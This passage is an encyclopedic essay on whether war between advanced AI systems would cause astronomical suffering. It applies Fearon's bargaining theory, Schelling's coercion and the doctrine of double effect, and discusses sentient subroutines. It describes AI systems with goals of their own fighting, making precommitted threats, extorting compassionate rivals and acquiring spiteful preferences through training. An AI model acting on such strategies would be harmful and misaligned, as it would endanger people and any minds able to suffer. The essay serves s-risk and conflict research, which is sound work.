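# Suffering as a byproduct of war between advanced AI systems

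## Why advanced AI systems might fight, and why suffering enters the question

Artificial intelligence systems may come to control large resources and pursue goals of their own, or goals that rival governments and companies have given them. Two such systems with incompatible goals could bargain or fight. A few researchers have asked how such a fight would affect beings that can suffer, including any minds that run on computers by then. Nobody has observed such a war, so these researchers rely mostly on arguments, and they borrow their main tools from political scientists who study why states go to war.

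### Suffering on a cosmic scale

The concern belongs to a wider literature on *s-risks*, short for suffering risks. Althaus and Gloor's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) defines these as risks of events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". An amount is significant if it is large compared with the future suffering that we should expect and could do something about. In practice, writers use the term for risks of suffering far beyond anything that has occurred on Earth. The paper comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on worst-case outcomes of advanced AI and has produced much of the writing on conflict between AI systems.

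An s-risk can occur even in a future that is good overall. Althaus and Gloor give the example of an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10³⁵ happy ones. The happy beings would outnumber the unhappy by ten billion to one, but there would still be more than a million billion times as many unhappy beings as there are people alive today. Such an event would be an s-risk but not an *existential risk*, the older term for an event that would wipe out humanity or permanently cut short its potential. However, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats s-risks as a special class of existential risk.

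Numbers of this size depend on space settlement and digital minds. Settling space would open up far more energy and material than Earth holds. A *digital mind* is a mind that runs on computer hardware, whether engineers designed it, trained it or copied it from a brain. DiGiovanni points out in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* that AI systems can scale in a way that human labour cannot, because code can be copied. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) warns that AI populations could quickly outnumber living humans. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) discusses billions or even trillions of sentient AIs, whose suffering could surpass all the suffering that humans have inflicted in history. These are projections of what copying would make possible.

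They also assume that a digital mind can suffer, which philosophers dispute and only some theories of consciousness allow. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one participant who had published on the topic thought it exceedingly unlikely (0.0001%) that current methods would produce a conscious system, but added that if they did, the resulting suffering could immediately exceed that of all factory farming by many orders of magnitude. The percentage is one person's impression, but most reasoning in this area similarly goes from a doubtful premise to an enormous consequence. Doubt about whether digital minds can suffer affects any estimate of their suffering, but not estimates for people and animals.

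Factory farming is often cited because it is the closest thing to a precedent. DiGiovanni cites at least 10 billion land animals killed for meat each year since 1970, a number that had risen to about 70 billion by 2020. The animals' suffering was a byproduct of producing cheap meat. Althaus and Gloor argue that an AI system with no concern for suffering would likewise be willing to create suffering minds for even a slight benefit to its objectives. Some of those minds might be "subroutines", or processes inside a larger machine. Althaus and Gloor find weak support for this in evolution, since natural selection is also indifferent to suffering and produced a great deal of it in wild animals, but they concede that an indifferent process could also create happy minds. DiGiovanni grants that the worst s-risks look much less likely than human extinction. The case for studying them rests on how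 much suffering they would involve and how few people study them.

### The puzzle of war

War looks like a strange choice for an intelligent system, because it destroys some of what the sides are fighting over. The political scientist James Fearon started from this problem in developing a widely used theory of war. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), he asked why two sides that can foresee the losses from a war do not avoid them by agreeing beforehand to something like its expected result.

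Suppose, for example, that two AI systems, A and B, dispute a stock of resources worth 100. If they fight, each has an even chance of taking everything, and each loses 10 in the fighting whether it wins or not. Fighting is then worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each of them on average. A is better off with any peaceful split that gives it more than 40, and B is better off with any that gives A less than 60, since B then gets more than 40. Both therefore do better with any split that gives A between 40 and 60 than they would by fighting.

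The result does not depend on even odds. If A's chance of winning is *p* and the two sides' costs are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, A prefers peace whenever its share exceeds 100*p* − *c*<sub>A</sub>, and B prefers peace whenever A's share stays below 100*p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. If A would win 80% of the time, the acceptable splits give A between 70 and 90. The range is still 20 wide because its width is the sum of the two costs, so higher costs leave more room for a deal.

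Fearon needed three assumptions for this. The first is that there is some true probability that A would win, even if the sides estimate it differently. The second is that neither side prefers an even chance of getting everything to the certainty of getting half. The third is that the sides can divide whatever they are contesting.

### Why agreement can still fail

Fearon explained war by identifying what keeps two rational parties from finding or keeping a bargain in that range. He gave most weight to private information and the inability to make binding promises.

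Each side knows things about its own weapons, plans and resolve that the other does not. In the example, suppose A and B each put their own chance of victory at 65%. Each now expects 55 from fighting, and no division of 100 gives both of them 55. They could resolve the disagreement by sharing what they know, but each can get a better deal by looking stronger than it is, and revealing a plan of attack may ruin it. Unverified claims don't help, because a weak side would make the same claims as a strong one.

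Fearon illustrates this with the Russo-Japanese War, which began in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and refused to make real concessions. The Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and a better army than the Russians supposed, but could not have shown this without losing some of that advantage.

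Commitment problems arise even when neither side is hiding anything. Suppose that attacking first raises a side's chance of winning from 50% to 65%, and that waiting for the other to attack lowers it to 35%. Either side can now get 65 − 10 = 55 by striking first, so each needs more than 55 to hold off. Together they need more than 110, and again there is only 100 to divide. Many splits would still be better for both sides than war, but they fail because neither side can trust the other to keep to them.

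A coming shift in power has a similar effect. A side that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to forgo the larger demands it will later be able to make, so the declining side may fight early. In Fearon's analysis, the declining side is less afraid of a later attack than of the peace it would have to accept later.

Fearon also considered whether rivals fight because the stakes can't be divided, as with a throne, but found this explanation less convincing. Rivals can usually compensate each other with something else, take turns, or draw lots. The explanation seems even weaker for AI systems, because the things they would most likely dispute, such as energy and computing hardware, can be divided.

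### From states to AI systems

In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) applied this theory to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, the part of their work on causes, defines *costly conflict* as conflict that leaves every party worse off, by its own standards, than some other available outcome. All the wars in the example above are costly in this sense.

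There are serious reasons to think very capable AI systems would avoid such wars. An AI might let its rival inspect a copy of it to verify its strength and intentions. Two AIs might jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Human governments can do neither, and these abilities could directly address the causes of war that Fearon thought most important.

Clifton gives several reasons for doubt. Early on, when several AI systems are gaining power at once, a system that stops to make itself transparent may fall behind the others. Systems may also become able to start a destructive war before they can design a trustworthy successor. Much later, when civilisations of AI systems face each other, their readiness to fight may depend on so many factors that no feasible inspection could establish it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that bargaining in general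 fails more because of the parties' incentives than because they lack ability, so general progress in AI may not prevent these failures. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), is pessimistic about war between AI and humans because AI capabilities are hard to measure and can jump suddenly. That argument applies only partly to war between AI systems, since two AI systems might understand each other far better than humans can understand either.

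Better commitment also creates a danger, which Clifton adds to Fearon's list. Parties may bind themselves to demands that turn out to be incompatible. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda on AI bargaining describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. If there is a delay before either can verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand, together claiming 120% of the resource. This can happen even if both are honest and can keep their commitments perfectly, because they have to commit before they know what the other will do.

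Incompatible demands don't have to lead to war. In DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, one agent may demand 50% of a resource and the other 70%. Each then does whatever it had planned for that case, which might be to attack or to leave the resource alone. Agents might also commit conditionally, for instance by promising to renegotiate if their first demands clash. How often advanced systems would take such precautions is unknown. Clifton warns that partial progress could even do harm, because a party whose commitments have become more credible may be bolder about making threats.

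The wars discussed so far are ones the AI systems themselves would rather have avoided. Clifton also argues that a conflict can be bad for us without being bad for them. A purely spiteful agent wants its rival to do badly, and an unforgiving one would rather punish its rival indefinitely than accept a settlement it dislikes. Clifton considers these pure cases quite unlikely, but milder versions matter too. Suppose the two sides are dividing the same stock of 100, and each dislikes its rival having a unit half as much as it likes having one itself. The range of acceptable splits shrinks from 40–60 to about 47–53, because the rival's losses in war now offset part of one's own. If the dislike is as strong as the liking, no agreement exists that both would prefer to fighting. Training could produce such preferences by accident. For example, selecting agents by how they score relative to their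 opponents rewards those that accept a loss to inflict a larger one.

Even without spite, the costs that each side counts may not include the suffering their war causes. The cost of 10 in the example covers only what A and B care about. If their war also causes agony in a billion digital minds to which both are indifferent, the cost to each side is still 10, the bargaining range is still 20 wide, and neither has any further reason to settle. Fearon mentions a similar case among humans, in which a leader enjoys the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear its costs. He thought such cases very important in practice but left them out of the theory. In a war between indifferent AI systems, everyone able to suffer could be in the position of those soldiers and citizens.

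A side that cares about suffering has more reason to keep the peace, but a ruthless opponent can exploit that concern. Althaus and Gloor note that if one faction is compassionate and the other is not, the second can extort the first by threatening to cause terrible suffering. If the victim refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat, the suffering is deliberate, and much of the literature on AI conflict and s-risks concentrates on preventing that outcome. But a war can also cause suffering that neither side uses as leverage. This suffering could occur in the processes that run the war, among populations in its path, or through the industries that supply it. How much suffering could the fighting itself cause in these ways, and how would it compare with the suffering from executed threats?

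## What counts as a byproduct of war

Suffering caused by the fighting itself can look the same from outside as suffering caused by carrying out a threat. If an AI system destroys a data centre that houses a million digital minds, it may want to eliminate the hardware, or it may want to show its rival that it will attack more data centres. Comparing the two kinds of suffering requires a rule for telling them apart.

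*Byproduct suffering* is suffering that comes from fighting or preparing to fight, where the plan of the side causing it would work just as well if nobody suffered. Suppose A bombs the factory that makes B's weapons, and the workers inside burn. Their suffering is a byproduct, because B would have lost just as many weapons if unfeeling machines had staffed the factory. Now suppose A captures minds that B cares about and hurts them until B hands the factory over. If the captives felt nothing, B would have no reason to give in, so their suffering is not a byproduct.

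Suffering can count as a byproduct whether or not A foresees it. Researchers who define intention for AI systems draw a similar line. In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent intends its final goal and any intermediate outcome that helps it get there, but not accidental side effects. Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) describes related accounts, on which an agent intends an outcome if its best plan would change if that outcome were impossible. Awkwardly, these accounts imply that someone who blows up a plane for the insurance money does not intend to kill the passengers, however certain their deaths are. Lawyers have a wider notion, *indirect intent*, which also covers side effects that are almost certain. It is too wide for this purpose because a capable AI system could foresee most of the suffering in a war it started, so almost nothing would count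 as a byproduct.

### Brute force and coercion

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished brute force from coercion. Brute force means taking what you want by overcoming an opponent's strength, while coercion means making the opponent give it to you to avoid pain or loss. Unlike brute force, which succeeds when used, the power to hurt succeeds best when held in reserve. Coercion also requires the pain to look avoidable, because a victim who expects to suffer whatever he does has no reason to comply.

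The same act can inflict suffering either as a byproduct or as a means of coercion. In Schelling's example, hunting down Comanches to exterminate them was brute force, while raiding their villages to make them behave was coercion, though the pain might have looked much the same. He tells a similar story about Genghis Khan, who at first killed defeated enemies because he thought he would never be safe while they lived. Later he used captives as leverage, forcing them, including women, children and old men, to march ahead of his army as the first victims of any resistance. The earlier massacres were atrocities, but most of the suffering in them was a byproduct, because killing the enemies painlessly would have removed the threat just as well.

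Schelling's distinction does not exactly match the test for byproducts, because pain can also serve brute force. Schelling points out that the bombs dropped on London in 1940 were pure violence against Londoners, but to the government they were a cause of inefficiency, since they disrupted transport and made people late for work or afraid to go. If the attacker were counting on fear to empty the factories, the bombing would weaken the government without coercing it. But the plan would still depend on people being afraid, so their fear would not be a byproduct.

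### Terror bombers and tactical bombers

Moral philosophers draw a similar distinction in the *doctrine of double effect*, which holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause, as a side effect, a harm that it would be wrong to cause as a means to the same good end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence provided that he does not intend the death. The usual modern example compares a terror bomber, who kills civilians to break the enemy's will, with a tactical bomber, who destroys a military target knowing that the raid will kill the same number of civilians nearby. Many people think that only the tactical bomber's raid could be permissible. Defenders of the doctrine still require the attacker to have a good enough reason for causing the deaths and to try to keep the harm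 down.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in a lecture printed in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values (1981), looked for a question that would separate the two pilots. He proposed asking each whether he would have been less likely to go through with the raid if he had believed that no civilians would die. The answer depends on what else the pilot is supposed to believe:

- If he changes that one belief and keeps all the others, both pilots would still fly. The terror bomber would go on believing, oddly, that the raid will lower morale.
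- If he also revises his beliefs about what must have happened for nobody to die, both would stay at home. The tactical bomber would infer that the factory had survived as well.
- If he revises only his beliefs about what the deaths would lead to, the terror bomber would stay at home and the tactical bomber would fly. Without deaths there is no loss of morale, but the factory still burns.

The test for byproduct suffering requires the last of these readings. When we imagine that nobody suffers, we imagine the same explosion without the pain or its effects.

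Bennett then argued that even the terror bomber does not strictly need anyone to die. He needs the civilians' bodies to be "inoperative" long enough for people to believe they are dead and for the war to end sooner. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, restates the point with civilians who hide in deep shelters until after the surrender. If the enemy government doesn't know about the shelters, the bomber's plan succeeds even though nobody dies.

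The objection also applies to suffering. Someone who tortures captives to influence their owner only needs the owner to believe the captives are in pain. A convincing fake would work as well, so the torture counts as a byproduct under the simple test, as does nearly every other harm the test was supposed to exclude. This also matters in practice for digital minds, because an AI system might be able to produce a persuasive record of agony that nobody felt.

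Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, replies to Bennett that something has to make the civilians appear dead. The terror bomber could have used holograms but chose killing, so killing is his means of creating that appearance. Delaney admits that this reply fails against a case from the philosopher Mark Johnston. In that case, an enemy inside an impregnable fortress can see only screens, which show whether nuclear weapons have gone off over civilian targets, and will surrender if they have. The attacker needs the detonations, but the deaths do nothing to bring about the surrender.

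Another reply is that some effects are too close to the intended one to separate from it. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, quote Philippa Foot's story of explorers in a flooding cave, trapped behind a fat man who is stuck in its mouth. If they dynamite him, they can hardly claim that they intended only to blow him to pieces and not to kill him. Foot conceded that it would be hard to say how close is too close. McMahan adds that the reply may rule out too much. Someone who stops a murderous attacker with a flame-thrower may intend only to disable him. If killing him is too close to disabling him to count as unintended, the doctrine forbids the self-defence that Aquinas wanted to allow.

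Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, tried to avoid relying on closeness. He requires only that an agent deliberately involve the victims in something that serves the agent's purpose and harms them. The terror bomber means his bombs to strike the civilians, so it doesn't matter whether he needs them dead. Fischer and colleagues answer with a story about Jack, who lies to Sam to get him out of the library so that Jack can ask Mary for a date. While Sam is on his way to the coffeehouse Jack recommended, a drunk driver kills him. Jack has used Sam, and Sam has died as a result, but Jack is nothing like a terror bomber. They argue that narrowing Quinn's definition to exclude Jack's case brings back the problem of closeness. A later paper, *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?*, concludes that the strongest version of the problem is still unsolved.

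Classifying the suffering in a war is easier than judging the people who cause it, and Bennett's cases can be handled with a small addition to the test. Suffering counts as a byproduct if the plan would work as well if nobody suffered *and everybody knew it*. An enemy who knew that the civilians were safe in their shelters would fight on, and so would the enemy in Johnston's fortress. Both plans would fail, so the suffering they cause is not a byproduct. The tactical bomber's plan would still succeed. So would the use of the flame-thrower, because an attacker who is out of action stays out of action even if everyone knows that he feels nothing. A plan to fake torture would also fail the test, but it would involve no suffering to classify.

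### Hard cases

A besieging army may starve a city so that the garrison becomes too weak to hold the walls, or so that the inhabitants beg their leaders to surrender. Lack of food would weaken soldiers even if they never felt hungry, so their hunger is a byproduct. But hunger pressures the inhabitants only because it hurts, so their suffering is not a byproduct. Many sieges work in both ways, and the besiegers may not know which effect they are relying on. Schelling says it has never been quite clear whether the blockades of the two world wars were meant to make war unendurable for civilians or just to weaken the enemy's forces. Planners did not need to choose as long as they regarded both purposes as legitimate.

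When an attacker has mixed purposes, it helps to ask how much of the suffering it would have caused even if the suffering gave it no advantage. When American forces shelled the Mexican city of Vera Cruz in 1847, foreign consuls asked General Scott for a truce so that women, children and neutrals could leave. Scott refused, counting on pressure from inside the city to hasten its surrender, and warned that his troops would fire on anyone who tried to get out. Some of the suffering from the shelling may have been a byproduct of attacking the city's defences, but Scott used the extra suffering of the people he kept inside as leverage.

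The same suffering can also be leverage for one side and a byproduct for the other. Schelling mentions reports that North Korean and Chinese forces housed prisoners of war near strategic targets to discourage air raids. If the bombers came anyway, the prisoners' suffering was a byproduct of the raid, but the captors had relied on the attackers' concern for the prisoners to prevent it.

The suffering caused by scorched earth is likewise a byproduct in some cases but not in others. A retreating army that burns its own crops leaves the invader without food whether or not the local farmers go hungry, so the farmers' hunger is a byproduct. Xenophon, whom Schelling quotes, described a commander whose plan depended on fear. The commander burned villages to terrify the neighbouring tribes, then sent word that those who did not submit would lose their villages and crops and die of hunger.

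Suffering caused by an executed threat is harder to classify. Suppose one AI system threatens to wreck a disputed stock of resources unless its rival withdraws. The rival wants the resources but is indifferent to the digital minds that run on them, so the threat would be just as strong if the hardware were empty. If the first system carries out the threat, the minds' suffering is a byproduct, even though the threat was deliberate. It would not be a byproduct if the threat had relied on that suffering to put pressure on the rival.

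Suffering caused by retaliation after deterrence has failed should count as the result of an executed threat, not as a byproduct. Schelling notes that killing a hundred million people would have been useless for stopping a Soviet attack, especially if the killing was to come afterwards. By then their suffering could gain the retaliating side nothing. But the prospect of it was supposed to prevent the attack, so the test should cover the whole policy, from making the threat to carrying it out. Schelling adds, in *The Art of Commitment*, that a deterrent threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener, provided that the other side believes it. An AI system that could bind itself in advance might make its threat believable and then be unable to stop when retaliation no longer served any purpose. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, considers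 ideas that favour revenge and carrying out threats to be plausible risk factors for s-risks.

A retaliatory strike on the attacker's remaining missiles would work just as well if nobody suffered, so any suffering it causes is a byproduct. Suffering inflicted purely for revenge is neither a byproduct nor part of a threat, because the avenger wants it for its own sake. Schelling gives the slaughter after the Crusaders took Jerusalem in 1099 as an example of violence with no shrewd purpose.

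In the last of these cases, an AI system forces sentient workers to build weapons. DiGiovanni regards the suffering of enslaved people as mostly unintended by slaveholders, except for corporal punishment. The same distinction applies to digital minds. If the work exhausts them or makes them miserable, their suffering is a byproduct, since the weapons would be no worse if the workers enjoyed making them. The suffering of a worker punished for being slow is not a byproduct, because the punishment works by causing pain. It is an executed threat against the worker, even if the enemy never hears of it.

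Training can blur the division between byproducts and means. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) suggests that AI systems might learn more efficiently with negative reward signals, and that sufficiently complex learners of this kind might be able to suffer. The suffering is a byproduct if a signal that caused none would train the system equally well, and strictly a means if the signal could not work without it. Even then, it would not be used to pressure anyone into giving in, so for a comparison with threats it belongs with the byproducts.

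### If all war is bargaining

Suffering in a war of attrition is harder to classify. Schelling writes that the Germans at Verdun, in the First World War, saw themselves as grinding up hundreds of thousands of French soldiers. The offensive was brute force if its purpose was to remove a military obstacle, but coercion if it was meant to make the loss of sons, husbands and fathers so painful that surrender would come as a relief. Each battle in a war of attrition also gives both sides evidence of how long the other will hold out.

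Some theorists would extend this to war in general. Sides often stop fighting while they could still continue, because they prefer the terms on offer to further losses. Schelling wrote that war now looks less like a contest of strength than a "bargaining process", and a dirty and extortionate one. If every battle is part of a negotiation, every loss puts pressure on someone, and it is doubtful whether any suffering in war is just a byproduct.

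According to *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners in the *Texas National Security Review*, few military officers see killing and dying as just a form of communication. That is weak evidence against the objection, since a battle can reveal a side's resolve whatever its officers think they are doing. Schelling gives a better reason for caution. He argued that in the great wars of the century up to 1945, armies usually had to defeat other armies before they could do decisive harm to the people behind them, and military victory settled the outcome. He thought nuclear weapons had changed this by allowing a side to do terrible harm without winning first. Nobody knows which pattern a war between AI systems would follow.

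The stronger answer is that systems can bargain through losses without anyone suffering. In the earlier example, two systems dispute a stock of 100 and would each lose 10 by fighting. By accepting heavy losses in an early battle, A may convince B that it is willing to lose the full 10. B can learn this from the losses because they consist of energy and hardware, which A values. If digital minds also suffer in the battle and neither system cares about them, their suffering adds nothing to A's losses, so B would learn nothing from it about A's resolve. A's plan would work just as well without the suffering, which would therefore be a byproduct even if the whole war were a negotiation.

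The objection is stronger when a side cares about those who suffer. The deaths at Verdun weakened the French army and also grieved French families, and there may be no exact answer to how much of that suffering the German plan needed. In such wars the difference between brute force and coercion is one of degree, so any division of the suffering between them will be rough. This problem matters less for AI systems that are indifferent to suffering than for human governments or AI systems that share human concerns.

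### War in the s-risk literature

Writers on s-risks have not classified war consistently. Baumann's typology, which he updated in 2022, has three main categories. *Incidental* s-risks arise when an efficient way of achieving some goal creates a great deal of suffering that nobody is actively trying to cause. The agents responsible are indifferent to the suffering, or would prefer to avoid it but are unwilling to make the necessary sacrifices. *Agential* s-risks arise when an agent actively wants to cause harm, for instance out of sadism, hatred or a desire for revenge. *Natural* s-risks, such as wild animal suffering on an astronomical scale, can arise without a powerful agent.

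Baumann discusses war under the agential heading, partly because war encourages sadism, tribalism and retribution, and because sides in an escalating conflict may threaten worst-case outcomes to make the other yield. But he also gives the combatants' suffering as a reason why large-scale warfare might amount to an s-risk. No one has to intend that suffering. It fits his definition of an incidental s-risk if a commander is indifferent to it, or regrets it but will not make the sacrifices needed to avoid it. Baumann offers his examples as informed guesses and says that the themes can overlap, so war can belong in more than one category without his classification being a mistake.

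DiGiovanni uses the same categories and also treats conflict between AI systems as an agential risk. DiGiovanni writes that when such systems fail to compromise, they may create disvalue as a "strategic tactic" even if none of them wants to cause harm for its own sake. This describes an executed threat well. DiGiovanni also compares the resulting s-risks to the suffering in past wars, but the comparison only partly fits, because Schelling says traditional military science treated such suffering as incidental. DiGiovanni's examples of incidental s-risks are forced digital labour, detailed simulations and the spread of wildlife through space. None of these is suffering from the fighting itself, so that suffering has no clear place in the scheme.

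Byproduct suffering and threats of suffering arise under different conditions. A threat to cause suffering works only on a target who cares about that suffering. Schelling observes that force can clear weeds or hold back a flood, but hurting gains nothing unless the victim can feel pain or has something to lose. He also remarks that a driver cannot intimidate an unmanned vehicle by threatening a collision. An AI system that did not care about suffering would be similarly immune to threats of torture, although a rival could still threaten its hardware.

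Two AI systems at war could cause a great deal of suffering as a byproduct even if neither cared about suffering or had any reason to torture anyone. If one of them did care about the suffering of others, its opponent could extort it by threatening to cause suffering, but it would also have a reason to fight in ways that hurt fewer minds.

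## Sentient processes in combat, logistics and war planning

A war between AI systems might involve no soldiers, but software would still have to guide weapons, repair damaged equipment and decide where to send spare parts. If some of that software can suffer, the war could cause a great deal of suffering even if it were fought on an uninhabited moon.

The argument that war between advanced AI systems would cause suffering as a byproduct has four premises. The AI systems would run vast numbers of processes during the war. Some of these processes would be *sentient*, meaning capable of experiences that feel good or bad. Some of the sentient processes would have bad experiences. The warring sides would not remove this suffering, either because they did not care about it or because removing it would take too many resources. The premise about numbers is close to certain. The evidence on sentience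 and bad experiences is indirect and comes from today's language models. The last premise is a prediction about systems that nobody has built.

### Suffering subroutines

A subroutine is a set of program instructions that performs one task, such as sorting a list. In 2011 Brian Tomasik, who writes about ways to reduce suffering, coined the phrase "suffering subroutines" for processes inside a larger system that may themselves be able to suffer. *What are suffering subroutines*, on his website Reducing Suffering, explains that people who use the phrase usually mean components too simple to advocate for themselves. His essay *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011) suggests that an advanced AI might find certain learning algorithms so useful that it ran them on a massive scale, and that these algorithms might resemble the pain programs in our brains closely enough to suffer.

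In *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik gives his reasons for expecting such processes. One is that sentience evolved on Earth, possibly more than once, so it is probably a useful design. Another comes from *global workspace theory*, a leading scientific theory of consciousness. On this theory, many unconscious processes in the brain work in parallel and compete for attention. The winner's information goes out to all the others, which adjust what they are doing, and we experience this broadcast as consciousness. Tomasik points out that many other systems work roughly this way. A stock exchange, for example, broadcasts each new price to many trading programs, which update their plans and store the price to learn from later. He doesn't claim to know whether stock exchanges are conscious, but he thinks future computing systems will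 often need a similar broadcast to keep their parts informed.

He also expects hierarchies. Companies and governments repeatedly develop structures in which workers report the most important news upwards and managers send instructions down, and an AI running large projects might do the same. It might set up research teams that compete for computing time, and each team, or each worker in it, could be enough like an agent to deserve concern.

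An AI at war would have many uses for such components. In a missile, one process might track the target, predict how it will dodge and choose among possible turns. In a damaged factory, another might find the broken power lines, isolate them and decide which machines to restart first. Each unit at the front might have an agent that bids against other units' agents for fuel, parts and computing time. War could also make these processes more sophisticated than they would be in peacetime. A peaceful AI could leave most decisions to a central planner, but in war an enemy would try to jam or cut the links between the centre and the front. Units that could make their own plans and monitor themselves would then have an advantage, and some theories tie consciousness to these abilities.

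Alice, the sceptic in the dialogue, replies that the parts of a single AI have no need to compete because they all serve one goal. She also argues that a well-designed system might solve many of its problems by calculation instead of running crowds of agents. If an AI knows how likely each action is to lead to each result, and how valuable each result is, it can work out the best plan without trial and error. Tomasik doubts that this would work for messy, specific problems, and adds that building anything in the physical world would still take workers and supervisors. Alice's objection is even weaker in a war, because each side hides its capabilities and keeps changing its behaviour, so neither could know the probabilities in advance.

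The number of minds involved is much less clear. A million drones might contain a million minds, one mind spread across the fleet, or billions if each drone's components count separately. Software tools routinely merge one subroutine into another without changing what the program does, and it would be odd if that halved the number of sufferers. Counting very small processes can make the number enormous, but the smaller the process, the weaker the case that it feels anything. Tomasik admits that he feels little sympathy for today's simple software. He notes that if trying to do something is enough to show a preference, two electrons that repel each other have a preference too.

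### Whether any of them would be sentient

No experiment has settled whether a computer process can be sentient. According to *computational functionalism*, consciousness depends on performing the right kind of computation, whatever the hardware, so a computer could in principle be conscious. Others think consciousness requires something more, such as a living body.

Researchers who accept functionalism, at least as a working hypothesis, can look for the kinds of computation that would make a system conscious. In 2023 Butlin, Long and colleagues drew up a list of 14 indicators from several scientific theories of consciousness. Those based on workspace theory, for instance, include a limited store of information that the rest of the system can use. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), the team concluded that no AI system of the time was conscious, but saw no obvious technical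 barrier to building one with the indicators. They set out the method more formally in 2025.

By July 2026 there was evidence of something like a workspace in a language model. In *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described a small internal space that Claude uses to hold and manipulate ideas without putting them into words. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, leading proponents of workspace theory, called the finding a landmark in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They note that the workspace appeared during training, without anyone building it in, because it was useful for flexible planning. This gives some support to Tomasik's guess that large systems tend to develop broadcasting on their own. But Dehaene and Naccache think a conscious machine would also have to gather information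 about itself and use it in its reasoning. Axios pointed out in *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) that Anthropic has not shown that Claude feels anything.

Anthropic nevertheless examines its models' welfare. Its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety, includes a welfare assessment with findings from an outside group, Eleos AI Research. The constitution Anthropic uses to train Claude leaves open whether Claude is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter in their own right, but calls the issue "live enough to warrant caution". Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, quotes that line to attack it in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026). He calls AI systems "internally hollow", denies that they suffer, and fears that people could not control a system that had learned to think of itself as possibly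 conscious.

Some sceptics go further and doubt that any computation would be enough for consciousness. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) cites several researchers, including Anil Seth and Ned Block, for the view that consciousness arises from non-computational features of living organisms. If they are right, no program would suffer in a war, whatever its task. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, think more narrowly that current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious because of their architecture, but do not rule out consciousness in artificial systems built differently.

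Even functionalists can reach opposite conclusions about the same system, depending on which theory they use. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) mentions the Digital Consciousness Model, which tries to address this by using probabilities to combine several theories. In *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today*, Berg (2025) argues that it is no longer tenable to dismiss the possibility that the most advanced systems are conscious. Many specialists seem to agree. In *What should AI be to us?*, Ford (2026) reports on a September 2026 conference on AI consciousness that drew nearly 300 people. In an informal poll at the opening session, nobody denied that current systems might have experiences, though people who reject the idea altogether are less likely to attend such a conference. Ford also found the biggest questions no closer to an answer than a year earlier.

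Nearly all of this evidence concerns large language models, so it is much more relevant to similar agents that plan supply routes, write code and negotiate with other units than to the simple controllers that would probably outnumber them. A program that turns radar readings into fin angles has no workspace and no model of itself, so it would lack most of the indicators. However, Tomasik suggests in a paper on learning programs that some of those in use today may be marginally sentient.

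This disagreement affects how many processes in a war we should expect to suffer. Sotala and Gloor (2017) observe in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that the simpler the algorithms that can suffer, the more likely an indifferent AI is to create large numbers of them by accident. If suffering requires something more specific, such as a particular kind of self-model, there may be far fewer sufferers, and most processes in a war would not suffer.

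### Damage signals, negative reward and deletion

A sentient process would not necessarily suffer in a war. Carl Shulman, from whom Tomasik learned of the idea in 2009, prefers the phrase "sentient subroutines" because some could be happy. Anyone who argues that war would make these processes suffer therefore has to explain what would make their experiences bad.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed that a system suffers only if it is conscious, experiences a state as its own, feels that state as bad, and cannot doubt it. Tomasik finds these requirements too narrow. A depressed person may feel that everything is bad without thinking of the badness as his own, and someone who has just stepped on a sharp object may be unsure whether it hurts. Metzinger calls his working concept rudimentary in *Suffering* (2016), but it is still useful for thinking about the signals that pass through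 a machine in combat.

A drone that loses a motor has to detect the loss and change how it flies, but it can do this without necessarily suffering. A circuit breaker also detects a fault and responds, and few people think it feels pain. In people, too, injury signals can occur without pain. Tomasik describes anaesthesia as blocking the path from the nerves that detect injury to the rest of the brain, so the patient feels no stress, makes no plans to escape and forms no traumatic memory. By analogy, a damage signal in a machine is more likely to involve suffering if it reaches the whole system and overrides its other priorities than if it only switches on a spare part.

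Negative reward looks more like pain. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, a training program scores the results, and the system becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. A scout drone might get +5 for every second in which it keeps its target in view and −8 for every second in which enemy radar detects it. But the minus sign alone can't make the score painful. Suppose that every training flight lasts ten minutes and the designers add 10 to the score for each second. The scores become +15 and +2, both positive, and yet the drone learns the same behaviour, because every course of action has gained the same amount. Tomasik concludes that the sign of the reward cannot tell us whether a simple learner feels pleasure or pain. (The trick fails if the system can affect how long the flight lasts. A missile that earned points for every second in the air would learn to keep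 circling.)

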